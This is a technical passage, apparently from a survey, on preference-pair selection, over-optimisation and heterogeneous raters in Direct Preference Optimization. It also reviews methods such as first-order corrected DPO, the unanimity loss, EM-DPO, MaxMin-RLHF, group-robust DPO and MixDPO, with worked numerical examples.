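Developers with a limited budget can try to choose informative pairs. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) sampled eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts from a DPO-trained LLaMA-3-8B. They used the model's own reward margins to decide which of the 28 possible pairs to label for each prompt. Choosing the pair with the smallest margin worked better than choosing at random, and choosing the one with the largest worked worse. In a second test, with one pair per prompt, training on the 15,000 pairs with the smallest margins gave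 a higher win rate than training on all 20,000.

A small margin means the policy barely distinguishes the two responses. Its ranking agreed with the label on only 54 or 55 per cent of small-margin pairs, compared with 61 to 63 per cent of large-margin pairs. Labels on small-margin pairs therefore provide more information that the policy hasn't already learned.

But a reward model supplied all the labels, and it can compare two similar responses as easily and consistently as two very different ones. People may be neutral or divided on the same pairs that the policy scores similarly. Establishing a 55 per cent preference takes 24 times as many ratings as establishing a 75 per cent one, which could cancel out the ratings saved by selecting pairs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored differences in how hard pairs are to judge. I would want a test with human raters before sending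 them only the close pairs.

Yang and colleagues cite earlier work that favours pairs with a large gap when the dataset is extremely small, and *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that such pairs make training converge faster. But fast convergence doesn't guarantee a good model. In *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), researchers paired the response with the highest reward score with various others. Pairing it with the worst response gave the lowest training loss, but the resulting models did worse than those trained on less extreme pairs. The researchers suspect this was due to overfitting.

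The outputs may matter more than how developers pair them. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that results depend mainly on the quality of the preferred response and less on the rejected one. A large contrast between the two helps mostly because it tends to come with a better preferred response. If none of the images of a square has a usable ramp, the model can't learn what a good ramp looks like, even from thousands of accessibility ratings. Developers might get more from spending money on better images than on more ratings.

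Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, compared five public DPO datasets under identical training settings. Llama-3.1-8B's average score on 14 benchmarks rose from 50.1 to 54.0 with the best dataset, but only to 50.2 with the worst. In four of the datasets, a separate reward model agreed with the recorded preference on 70 to 80 per cent of pairs. The researchers then selected pairs from all five datasets, using ratings of prompt quality and the reward model's scores. Their selection was 30 per cent smaller than the best single dataset, and training on it gave better results on key benchmarks.

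This is good evidence that a smaller, carefully selected set of pairs can work better than a larger one on mathematics, programming and factual questions, which make up much of that test. It is weaker evidence that the same holds for contested preferences. A pair that contradicts the reward model may contain an error, but it may also record a taste that the model's scores don't reflect, and the filter would remove both.

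### When further training makes a model worse

A policy learns from an imperfect estimate of what people want, so with enough training its outputs can keep scoring higher on that estimate while people like them less. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect in the older procedure, using a "gold" reward model in place of people.

DPO has no separate reward model, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same pattern. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts, at seven values of $\beta$. As the policy moved away from the reference model, its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell. When the penalty was weak, most runs of the largest model did best after training on a quarter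 of the data, then got worse.

A formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these results well. If $q$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, then quality follows

$$R(q)=q\,(a-b\log q)$$

The derivative, $a-b-b\log q$, is zero at the peak, $q=e^{a/b-1}$. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on model size and the amount of preference data, so more ratings may allow a policy to move further before it gets worse.

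Repeated passes over the same data can also make a policy worse. In one *Tulu 3* test, a version of DPO that corrects for length raised the average benchmark score from 55.7 to 57.3 after one pass through UltraFeedback. With the same settings, a run with three passes ended at 53.4, below the starting model's score.

Over-optimisation makes learning curves harder to interpret. In a single pass, twice as many pairs also means twice as many training steps. For the models in *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI tuned the size of the preference dataset along with the learning rate, because stopping early proved important. A flat or falling curve may therefore mean that training went too far, and the extra ratings might still have helped with a higher $\beta$ or a lower learning rate.

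Developers can't use the training loss to decide when to stop training. Rafailov and colleagues found that neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit rewards had much relation to a DPO model's win rate. Finding where the win rate peaks requires new comparisons of the model's outputs, so developers should set aside part of the rating budget for evaluation.

### What more ratings can't change

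With enough varied pairs, a representative panel and training stopped at the right time, the policy would come close to the target set by DPO's objective. For two outputs, that target is the share of votes. For more than two, it is a ranking that can depend on which outputs people compared. Extra ratings make the estimate of the target more precise but don't change the target itself.

In the earlier example, the joke gets 56 per cent of the votes, but the plain answer has the higher average reward because one rater in ten finds the joke offensive. If developers collect 15 independent votes, the plain answer will win a majority by luck about 32 per cent of the time. With 1,001 votes, it will win less than once in 10,000 attempts. So if developers want the highest average reward, collecting more ratings makes them less likely to get the right result. To notice the problem, they would have to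 see that the same people keep voting against such jokes.

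## What must be known about the raters to serve them all?

Researchers can tell that the same people keep objecting to a kind of joke only if the dataset records which votes came from the same person. Public preference datasets often omit this. Shirali and colleagues prove that with anonymous votes alone, no fixed number of comparisons is enough to rank outputs by average reward in every population. Linking two votes to each rater allows a partial correction. If every rater's type is known, the ranking can be learned, at least in theory, but learning it takes many more ratings or a separate model for each type.

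### Anonymous votes

In an example from one of Shirali and colleagues' proofs, two equally common types of rater compare one output with any alternative. The first type chooses the output with probability $2/3+\tau$ and the second with probability $2/3-\tau$, so it wins two thirds of the votes whatever $\tau$ is. But its average lead in reward rises from 0.69 when $\tau$ is zero to 1.41 when $\tau$ is 0.3, because the first type's reward gap grows to 3.37 while the second's falls only to −0.55.

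Identical votes can even hide opposite rankings. Here two populations compare outputs A and B:

| | Two thirds of raters choose A | The other third choose A | All votes for A | Average reward of A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 70% of the time | 10% of the time | 50% | −0.17 |
| Population 2 | 30% of the time | 90% of the time | 50% | +0.17 |

B has the higher average reward in the first population and A in the second. A million anonymous votes would look the same in both, and DPO's ideal reward margin is zero in both.

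The same problem arises with any number of outputs. If we multiply everyone's rewards in any population by 100 and add indifferent raters until the original ones make up 1 per cent of the total, the average reward doesn't change, but nearly all the votes are now coin tosses. If the original raters all had a reward gap of 1 in favour of A, A now gets 50.5 per cent of the votes. Larger multiples bring the share as close to 50 per cent as we like, so for any number of votes there is a population in which they provide almost no information.

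Even so, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey from 2026, notes that a learned policy may achieve approximately high welfare, and the distortion bounds of Gölz and colleagues limit how much welfare it can lose in the worst case. Under stronger assumptions, statisticians can also recover the raters' preferences. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), they can recover a mixture of exactly two Bradley-Terry types, apart from a negligible set of special cases, if there are at least five outputs and raters compare every pair. But developers rarely know that there are exactly two types, and a language model can write far too many answers for raters to compare every pair.

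*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) keeps the votes anonymous but adds the time each one took. In its model, a rater's preference builds up until it reaches a threshold, so people with strong preferences tend to choose faster. With a linear model of preferences, a weighted average of the response times gives a consistent estimate of the population's average preference. But people also take longer when an answer is long or they are interrupted, and bored raters may choose quickly without having a strong preference.

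### Two votes from the same person

Linking two votes by the same rater requires only a random code, not the rater's name or type. Suppose half the raters have a reward gap of 2 in favour of A and the other half have a gap of 0.5 in favour of B. The first half choose A 88 per cent of the time and the second half 38 per cent, so A gets 62.9 per cent of the votes. DPO's ideal margin is then 0.53, while the average reward gap is 0.75.

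If every rater chose A with the same probability of 62.9 per cent, a rater asked twice would choose A both times in 39.6 per cent of cases. In this population the figure is 45.9 per cent, because raters in the first half nearly always choose A again. The difference of 6.3 percentage points equals the variance of the raters' choice probabilities.

In general, let $J_1$ be the probability that a random rater chooses A both times, and $J_2$ the probability that she chooses A first and B second. Their sum is A's share of the vote. The variance of the reward gap is then approximately

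$$V=\frac{J_1-(J_1+J_2)^2}{\sigma'(d)^2}$$

The numerator is the variance of the choice probabilities, and dividing by the squared slope of $\sigma$ converts it into units of reward. Shirali and colleagues also prove that no estimator of the usual kind, which minimises a sum of losses over single votes, can recover this variance from anonymous data.

DPO assumes that the vote share equals $\sigma$ of the average reward gap. A Taylor expansion around that average gives a better approximation:

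$$\mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)]\;\approx\;\sigma(d)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(d)\,V$$

The term between these two disappears because the raters' deviations from the average cancel. First-order corrected DPO uses the right-hand side as the policy's predicted vote share and otherwise trains as before. In the example, the ideal margin rises from 0.53 to 0.77, close to the true average of 0.75.

The correction is less useful when a minority feels very strongly. $\sigma''$ is negative for positive margins and positive for negative ones, so the formula always corrects as if disagreement had pulled the vote towards an even split. It therefore tends to widen margins rather than reverse them. In the offensive joke example, the average reward favours the plain answer by 0.6, but DPO's ideal margin favours the joke by 0.24, and the correction increases this to 0.28.

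It also cannot distinguish the two populations in the table, because in both, a rater who makes the choice twice picks A both times in 33 per cent of cases. A third vote linked to the same rater would distinguish them, since raters pick A all three times in 22.9 per cent of cases in the first population and 26.1 per cent in the second.

People who see the same pair twice may remember their first answer. To avoid this, the method trains a separate network on votes by the same person on different pairs, to predict how likely one person is to make both choices. Developers can then enter the same pair twice to estimate the variance. This estimate is only as accurate as the network's predictions.

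Shirali and colleagues tried the correction in their artificial setting of 40 numbers in a circle, where ordinary DPO had concentrated on the responses in the middle. The corrected version favoured the outer responses, as the best policy does. With 40 responses to rank, widening some margins more than others can change the order.

Making the correction stronger than its theoretical value brought the policy even closer to the best one. The theory doesn't explain why a stronger correction would help, so the extra strength may be compensating for terms that the approximation leaves out. The correction was not tested on a language model.

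Two votes per person is a modest requirement, but longer records may be harder to get. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that even a platform that collects many comparisons may struggle to get repeated ones from any single user.

### One vote from every type

If one rater of each type judges every pair, developers can learn the average reward exactly, given enough data. The method ignores every pair on which the types disagree. Let $n$ be the number of types, all equally common, and $\bar\Delta$ the average reward of A minus that of B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater's odds of choosing A are $e^{\Delta_u}$. Multiplying these odds across the types gives the odds that a unanimous verdict favours A:

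$$P(\text{all choose A}\mid\text{all agree})=\sigma\Big(\sum_u\Delta_u\Big)=\sigma(n\bar\Delta)$$

So the loss is $-\log\sigma(n\,d)$ on a unanimous pair and zero on any other pair. For unanimous pairs, this is the ordinary DPO loss with $d$ multiplied by $n$.

In the first population from the table, treated as three equal types, all three choose A with probability $0.7\times0.7\times0.1$, or 4.9 per cent, and all three choose B with probability 8.1 per cent. A therefore wins 38 per cent of the unanimous verdicts, and the ideal margin is −0.17, which equals the average gap. In the second population, A wins 62 per cent and the margin is +0.17. The strength of a type's feelings affects the result because a type that strongly dislikes an output almost never votes for it, and so can block a unanimous verdict in its favour.

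The price is the number of discarded ratings. If every choice were an independent coin toss, $n$ types would agree on a share $2^{1-n}$ of the pairs:

| Rater types | Pairs with full agreement | Ratings collected per usable pair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 12 |
| 6 | 3.1% | 192 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 5,120 |

If the 30 intersectional groups in DIVE each chose at random, they would all agree on about one pair in 540 million. Real groups share many judgements and would agree far more often, but mostly on uncontroversial pairs, so the loss would have the least data about the outputs that divide people.

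Unanimity is also sensitive to careless clicks. We can model the joke's raters as ten equal types, nine with a reward gap of 0.5 in its favour and one with a gap of 10.5 against it. If 2 per cent of all votes are random clicks, the offended type appears to choose the joke 1 per cent of the time instead of almost never, and the average gap the method finds shrinks from −0.6 to −0.02. At 3 per cent, the average gap becomes positive, which favours the joke.

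The method also gives each type equal weight, whatever its size. To be weighted by size, a type with nine times as many people as another would need nine raters on each pair, which would make unanimity rarer.

### Why the split votes go to waste

Discarding every split vote seems wrong in a method for people who disagree, so Shirali and colleagues looked for a loss that uses those votes too. They proved that with more than three types of rater, any loss that leads to the best policy must ignore pairs with a split vote. The theorem assumes that the types are equally common and follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the loss depends on the outputs only through their probabilities under the policy and the reference model.

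Suppose four types of rater vote A, A, B, B. The probability of that vote depends on each type's own reward gap, but DPO's margin is a single number. The odds of all four choosing A rather than all four choosing B are the only odds that depend on just the sum of the gaps.

The proof derives a contradiction from this. It uses populations in which most types are nearly certain how they will vote and their preferences cancel out, so one or two undecided types determine the average. Only a few voting patterns then occur, and all of them are split. At the correct margin, the training steps from these patterns must cancel out however the undecided types lean, which is possible only if every step is zero.

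Methods that estimate each type's rewards separately can still use the information in the split votes, and so can approximate methods such as first-order corrected DPO. The theorem rules out only losses that train the policy directly and reach exactly the right target. It doesn't cover the case of three types.

### The test on Llama-3-8B

The language-model experiment used the simulated raters who preferred long, short or medium texts. Shirali and colleagues took pairs of chatbot responses from Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, and replaced the human labels with these raters' choices, which depended only on the combined length of prompt and response. The score is the share of test pairs on which the trained model agrees with the average reward:

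| Training data and loss | DPO | Separate reward model |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per pair, from a random type | 67.4% | 89.6% |
| Unanimous votes, loss for unanimous pairs | 71.7% | 93.9% |

Accuracy rose in all five repetitions of each experiment, but the gains for DPO ranged from 1.0 to 8.7 percentage points. (The paper equates the average gain of 4.3 points with 368 test cases. With the 17,104 test pairs it describes, the figure should be about 735.)

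The experiment avoided the method's main drawback, which is losing the pairs that raters disagree on. For each pair, the researchers kept drawing new votes from the three simulated types until all three agreed, so all 160,800 training pairs got a unanimous label. That took at least three votes per pair, and about twelve if the choices were close to even, compared with one for ordinary DPO. Real raters who disagree would mostly give the same answers if asked again. The gain shows that the unanimity loss can work in a large model, but not that it makes good use of a fixed number of ratings.

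Using a reward model instead of DPO also made a bigger difference than using unanimous votes. Even the reward model trained on anonymous votes was about 18 points more accurate than DPO with the unanimity loss. Length is easy for a network to learn because it is visible in every text. The test doesn't measure how well either approach would recover disagreements about religion or safety, where nobody knows the true average reward.

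### Choosing from three

So far, every rater has chosen between two outputs. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that adding a third option can reveal differences between raters without any record of who they are.

Suppose half the raters give short, medium and long summaries rewards of −2, 0 and 2, and the other half give them 2, 0 and −2. Comparisons between any two lengths then split evenly, as they would if all the raters were indifferent. Suppose instead that each rater picks a favourite from all three, and the chance of picking a summary with reward $r$ is proportional to $e^{r}$, the natural extension of the Bradley-Terry model. Medium summaries then get only 12 per cent of the first choices, compared with 33 per cent if the raters were indifferent. With enough raters, one such choice from each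 can distinguish these divided raters from indifferent ones.

The general result comes from econometrics. Chidambaram and colleagues assume that a rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the output, such as relevance and style, and that the weights vary between people. They restate a theorem by Fox and colleagues from 2012, under which choices among three or more options determine the whole distribution of weights. It has three further conditions:

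- Extreme weights must be rare enough for the distribution's averages, variances and higher moments to define it.
- The features must vary freely over some range that includes zero.
- A rater's weights must not affect which prompts and outputs she sees.

The last condition fails if, for example, people with strong religious views ask a chatbot different questions from other people. The choice model matters too. If people pick a middle option simply as a compromise, medium summaries get more votes than the formula predicts, and the raters seem less divided than they are.

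If each rater makes only one choice between two options, the distribution of preferences cannot be identified even with infinitely many raters. When half the population has one set of weights and the other half has the exact opposite, the population splits evenly on every pair, whatever those weights are. Collecting many varied comparisons from each person would also solve the problem, but the number needed grows with the number of features, which is very large in a realistic reward model.

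This counterexample doesn't show that the average reward gap is hidden as well, because that average is zero in all its populations. If rewards are weighted sums of features, small differences between outputs can reveal the average even in anonymous two-way votes, because $\sigma$ is almost a straight line near zero. For example, a milder joke might differ from the plain answer by a tenth as much on every feature. The reward gaps would then shrink to 0.05 for nine raters in ten and −1.05 for the tenth, and the milder joke would get only 48.7 per cent of the votes. About 5,800 decisive ratings could be enough to detect that the average rater is better off with the plain answer.

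This does not conflict with Shirali and colleagues' impossibility result, because that result assumes nothing about how rewards for different outputs are related. But the linear assumption may be wrong for offence. People may not mind a mild joke at all, and many would rate two nearly identical answers as equal.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way choices on phrases from a personality questionnaire, with simulated raters of three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each rater made one choice. EM-DPO, their method for sorting raters into hidden groups during training, produced several models, and the table shows how often the best model for each personality predicted its choices:

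| Training | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, hidden types | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Three options, hidden types | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Known types and plentiful data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Adding a third option helped with the opposed personalities, which in theory two-way votes can't separate. But each answer also gives more information, because choosing a favourite ranks it above two alternatives at once, so some of the gain might have appeared even if two-way votes could separate the personalities. With plenty of data, knowing the raters' types improved the predictions far more than adding an option did.

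### A reward model for each type

For developers who know the raters' types, Shirali and colleagues suggest a less direct method that uses every rating. Developers train a separate reward model on each type's votes, average the models' scores for each output, and use the averages to relabel the preference pairs. They then train a policy on the new labels with ordinary DPO, which still avoids reinforcement learning. If the reward models are accurate, this optimises the policy for the average reward.

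Relabelling should preserve the size of the average gap. In the joke example, the gap of −0.6 means the new labels should favour the joke 35 per cent of the time. If developers always mark the output with the higher average as the winner, the labels lose this information.

With this route, each type only has to rate enough varied pairs for its model to predict the rest, whereas the unanimity loss needs every type to rate every pair. Developers can also weight the types by their share of the population, or give a disadvantaged group more weight, and can change these weights later without collecting new ratings.

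The main weakness is that votes barely show how strong a very strong preference is. Fifty votes will usually be unanimous whether the raters' reward gap is 5 or 10.5. Yet if the offended raters' gap were 5 instead of 10.5, the joke would trail the plain answer by only 0.05 on average instead of 0.6. The reward model's estimate of such a gap may depend more on its training settings than on the votes. Small groups are also a problem, because a model trained on one person's ratings learns her taste instead of her group's. Shirali and colleagues also point to the computing power and storage needed for a separate model for every type.

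### What the records reveal about the raters

Each method needs a different record of the raters, and some records are much safer to keep than others. Twenty independent choices between two equally popular options can be made in about a million ways. Anyone who knows how a person answered those questions could therefore probably find her record among thousands of others, even if a random code replaced her name, and then read the rest of her answers.

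First-order corrected DPO can avoid most of this risk because it needs only two linked votes at a time. Developers could give a rater a new code after every second comparison, so that someone who rates 200 pairs appears in the data as 100 people. But nobody could then estimate her reliability or notice that 18 people had supplied the whole dataset. Three-way choices don't require linked votes.

Training a separate reward model for each type of rater requires a type label on every vote, but not a record of which votes came from the same person. In a large panel, a label such as "aged 18 to 27" reveals little about a rater, but one that combines disability, ethnicity, age and gender may describe only one person and identify her much as her name would. Merging small groups with others, as Homan and colleagues did with their four Middle Eastern and North African raters, protects their members,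 but the small groups then lose their own reward models.

Developers could instead keep the type labels private and publish only the pairs relabelled with average rewards. Outsiders could train on those pairs without learning who the raters were, but they couldn't check whether the average served any group badly, or recalculate it with different weights.

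## Should there be one model, several, or one for each user?

Instead of averaging the rewards, developers who know which raters gave which votes can train one policy to protect the group it serves worst, train a separate policy for each rater type, or adapt the policy to each user. The choice depends on what the model should do when people disagree.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three possible aims. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a square should have a playground or a dog run, and 60 per cent of residents want the playground.

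- An Overton-pluralistic model gives every reasonable answer, so it makes the case for both. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a substantial part of the population agrees with it. (In politics, the Overton window is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.)
- A steerable model answers faithfully from a viewpoint that the user names, so it argues for the dog run when asked to answer as a dog owner.
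- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the population does, so it recommends the playground 60 per cent of the time.

A single DPO policy can learn to give a range of answers within one response if raters prefer responses that do so, because each label covers a whole response. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) mentions the argument that ordinary training already suits this aim, since long chatbot answers tend to include a few perspectives. But Sorensen and colleagues point out that people also like assertive answers, which works against this aim. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give a range of answers, but uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO. Image generators have a further problem, because one picture can't show a playground and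 a dog run in the same spot. DPO's loss scores each image separately, so it doesn't reward a varied set.

A single policy can also be steered towards different viewpoints if the prompt names the viewpoint and the training pairs come from people who can judge it. The same output can then have different implicit rewards under different prompts. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a model may respond to a named viewpoint without representing it faithfully.

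DPO matches a population's distribution of answers only by coincidence. In the earlier example of a 60–40 vote, it did so at $\beta=1$ but not at $\beta=0.1$. With three outputs, even $\beta=1$ may not be enough. If some raters love long summaries, others love short ones, and every pairwise vote between long, medium and short is tied, DPO would not change a reference model that writes each length equally often. A third of the model's summaries would be medium, although only 12 per cent of those raters would choose a medium summary from all three.

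Sorensen and colleagues compared the survey answers of several language models with those of real populations, before and after alignment training. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For US answers, the distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. It also rose in nearly every other comparison. One exception was GPT-3, which moved closer to people's answers on a personality test. The models had gone through various kinds of fine-tuning, so the results don't isolate the effect of DPO.

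### Protecting the person who gets least

The three park designs from earlier show how protecting the worst-served person can differ from maximising the average. One resident puts accessibility first, with a weight of 0.8, and the other puts comfort first. A resident's regret for a design is how much less she values it than her favourite.

| Design | Value to accessibility-first resident | Value to comfort-first resident | Average | Lower of the two values | Larger regret |
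|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level plaza | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Terraced garden | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Garden with one ramp | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.24 |

The plaza has the highest average, but the garden with one ramp has the highest minimum. Choosing the garden over the plaza means the accessibility-first resident loses 0.24 while the other resident gains only 0.09, and this kind of trade is the usual objection to maximising the minimum.

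Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply this rule to language models. They sort raters into hidden groups, train a reward model $r_u$ for each group $u$, and then use reinforcement learning to find the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_u(x,y)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

They also prove a lower bound on how much a group loses when developers fit one reward to everybody. The bound is larger for small groups with unusual preferences. In their demonstration with film reviews, the majority wanted positive reviews and hardly cared about length, while the minority wanted short ones and hardly cared about tone. Training with a single reward produced very positive reviews without regard to length. A short, positive review would have suited both groups, so a single reward can fail a minority even when its preferences are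 compatible with the majority's.

As with ranking by the worst criterion, the difficulty is that preference pairs don't fix the zero point of each group's values, so they don't determine which group gets least. Suppose we add 0.1 to all of the comfort-first resident's values. Her votes stay the same, but the plaza's lower value rises from 0.50 to 0.60, above the garden's 0.56, so the same votes can support either choice.

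Shirali and colleagues use the same freedom to add constants to prove that only a weighted sum gives a well-defined ranking. Let $f$ combine the types' rewards for an output into one score. The ranking must stay the same whatever constant we add to each type's rewards. They infer that the difference between two outputs' scores can depend only on how much each type's reward differs between them. The effects of successive changes in reward must then add up, so a continuous $f$ must be a weighted sum plus a constant. (An increasing function of a weighted sum would rank outputs identically, so the proof settles the ranking but not the exact formula.) The result rules out the max-min rule and Nash welfare, which multiplies people's rewards.

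MaxMin-RLHF therefore needs a source other than the votes to set each group's zero point. If developers use the reward models' raw scores, which group counts as worst off may depend on how they trained or rescaled those models.

### Protecting the group with the highest loss

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid the zero-point problem by comparing the groups' DPO losses, which depend only on reward margins. If $\mathcal{D}_g$ contains the preference pairs from group $g$, their objective is

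$$\min_\pi\;\max_g\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_g)$$

(The method is abbreviated to GRPO but is unrelated to group relative policy optimisation.) Training begins with a weight for each group. At each step, the algorithm draws a pair, raises the weight of that pair's group according to the loss on the pair, and rescales all the weights. It then updates the policy in proportion to the group's weight. The weight increase and the policy update are both larger for groups with few pairs, to compensate for the algorithm drawing them less often. Groups with high accumulated losses end up with the most influence.

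Suppose nine tenths of the raters choose output A 90 per cent of the time, and the rest choose it 10 per cent of the time. The ideal reward margin under ordinary DPO is 1.52 in favour of A. Under group-robust DPO it is zero, because any move towards one group's preference raises the other group's loss.

Ramesh and colleagues also add the group's name to each prompt. The policy can then learn a margin of 2.20 for the majority and −2.20 for the minority, so neither group has to compromise. The group weights then mainly affect how well the network learns each group's preferences. But users benefit only if they state their group, and a user who belongs to two groups needs a prompt that covers both.

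The group with the highest loss may be the one whose raters are least consistent. The lowest possible average loss is 0.673 for a group that chooses its preferred output 60 per cent of the time, and 0.325 for a group that does so 90 per cent of the time. Once the inconsistent group is at its minimum, reducing the other group's loss below 0.673 does not improve the objective. The other group reaches that loss with a margin of only 0.05, when its ideal margin is 2.20. The method could therefore stop improving the policy for a group with clear preferences because another group's ratings are noisy.

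Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their objective may be too conservative and lower average performance, and explore a compromise with ordinary training. They report that their method improved results for the worst-performing groups and made losses more even between groups on opinion data from around the world.

### Finding types and training a policy for each

If nobody has recorded the raters' groups, developers can try to infer them. Chidambaram and colleagues do this with EM-DPO, which keeps one policy for each hidden type. "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a standard way of fitting a model with hidden categories. Training works as follows:

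1. Developers choose a number of types and make that many copies of the reference model. They sort the raters roughly by the texts they preferred, since identical copies would explain every vote equally well and never separate.
2. For each rater, the algorithm calculates how probable each type is, given her votes.
3. It sets each type's estimated share of the population to the average of these probabilities.
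4. It trains each policy with DPO on everyone's pairs, weighting a rater's pairs by the probability that she belongs to that policy's type. It then returns to step 2.

In step 2, the probability that rater $i$ belongs to type $u$ is

$$q_{iu}=\frac{h_u\prod_j P_u(v_{ij})}{\sum_{t}h_{t}\prod_j P_{t}(v_{ij})}$$

where $h_u$ is the type's estimated share and $P_u(v_{ij})$ is the probability that the type's policy gives to the rater's $j$th vote. Suppose there are two equally common types. If one policy gives each of a rater's votes a probability of 70 per cent and the other gives each 40 per cent, a single vote makes her 64 per cent likely to belong to the better-fitting type. Five such votes make it 94 per cent.

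The main test used 1,500 simulated raters. Each answered 32 survey questions, and their answers matched the proportions of real answers from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. The table shows the percentage of new votes that the trained policies predicted correctly. For the methods with several policies, the researchers used the policy that suited each country best.

| Training | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
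|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68.1 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| EM-DPO | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.7 | 76.7 |
| A policy for each known country | 70.3 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 77.9 |

EM-DPO did better than ordinary DPO for Britain, the smallest group, and Pakistan, the largest, but worse for the other two countries. Averaged over the four countries, accuracy was 73.0 per cent for ordinary DPO, 73.5 for EM-DPO and 74.0 when the country was known, so even knowing the types perfectly added only about one point. Chidambaram and colleagues emphasise that EM-DPO produced larger reward margins, but a larger margin doesn't mean that the policy ranks more pairs correctly.

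### Combining the policies by regret

When users' types are unknown, Chidambaram and colleagues combine the policies into one that keeps the largest regret small. If $\pi_u$ is the policy for type $u$ and $s_u$ is its implicit reward, the regret of a shared policy $\pi$ for that type is

$$R_u(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_u}[s_u(y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[s_u(y)]$$

Adding a constant to a type's rewards doesn't change its regret, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. In the park example, the garden with one ramp has the smallest maximum regret whatever constants we add. Shirali and colleagues' proof doesn't rule this out, because regret compares an output with a type's other options and not just with other types' rewards. Regret still needs a common unit, because doubling one resident's values would double all her regrets.

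The algorithm first gives each type equal weight and trains a shared policy with DPO. It then measures each type's regret, gives more weight to types with large regret, and trains again. Another version keeps the separate policies and picks one at random for each request, with probabilities chosen to minimise the largest regret.

On the survey data, the shared policy's largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO and 3.54 for picking among the separate policies with equal probability. On the personality questionnaire, the figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26. These are clear improvements on the chosen measure, but the regrets come from the learned policies' own implicit rewards, and nobody checked whether people would be happier. The regret formula also leaves out the KL penalty, so a shared policy that moves further from the reference model can get a higher implicit reward than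 a type's own policy. This may be why the shared policy had no regret for three of the four types in the survey data.

It's also unclear how much the regrets influenced training. With the published algorithm and settings, a regret gap of 3 makes one type's weight only 3 per cent larger than another's. Ordinary DPO gives Pakistan more than twice Britain's influence because Pakistan has more raters, so much of the improvement may come simply from giving the types equal weight.

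### When preferences differ only in strength

Real preferences probably vary continuously and don't fall into four types. Imai and colleagues model one kind of continuous variation with MixDPO. They treat $\beta$ as a measure of how sharply a rater distinguishes two outputs, and average over its possible values:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MixDPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\,\sigma(\beta\,\Delta)\big]$$

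Here $\Delta$ is the reward margin before multiplying by $\beta$. MixDPO tries two families of distributions for $\beta$, lognormal and gamma, and learns the distribution's parameters along with the policy. It needs no group labels, but it also doesn't learn which raters have strong preferences.

Averaging over $\beta$, as MixDPO does, mostly reduces the influence of surprising labels. Suppose $\beta$ is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, which averages to the usual 0.1. If a label contradicts the policy with a margin of −3 under ordinary DPO, MixDPO's gradient on the log-probabilities is only about a sixth as large. This limits the damage from careless ratings, but like RE-PO, MixDPO may also discount the ratings of a consistent minority.

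The main results are win rates against the same model before preference training, in per cent, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge:

| Data and model | DPO | MixDPO, lognormal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
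| Anthropic HH, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| Anthropic HH, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

The abstract highlights the gamma version's 11.2-point gain on PRISM, but that version did much worse than DPO on Anthropic HH, the public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. The paper's appendix has a second set of win rates for the same methods, in which DPO scores 58.7 on PRISM with Pythia and the gain shrinks to 5.3 points. In that set, a lognormal distribution fixed in advance scores 63.5, compared with 61.0 for the learned one that the researchers recommend. Letting $\beta$ vary may help, but these results don't show that learning its distribution helps.

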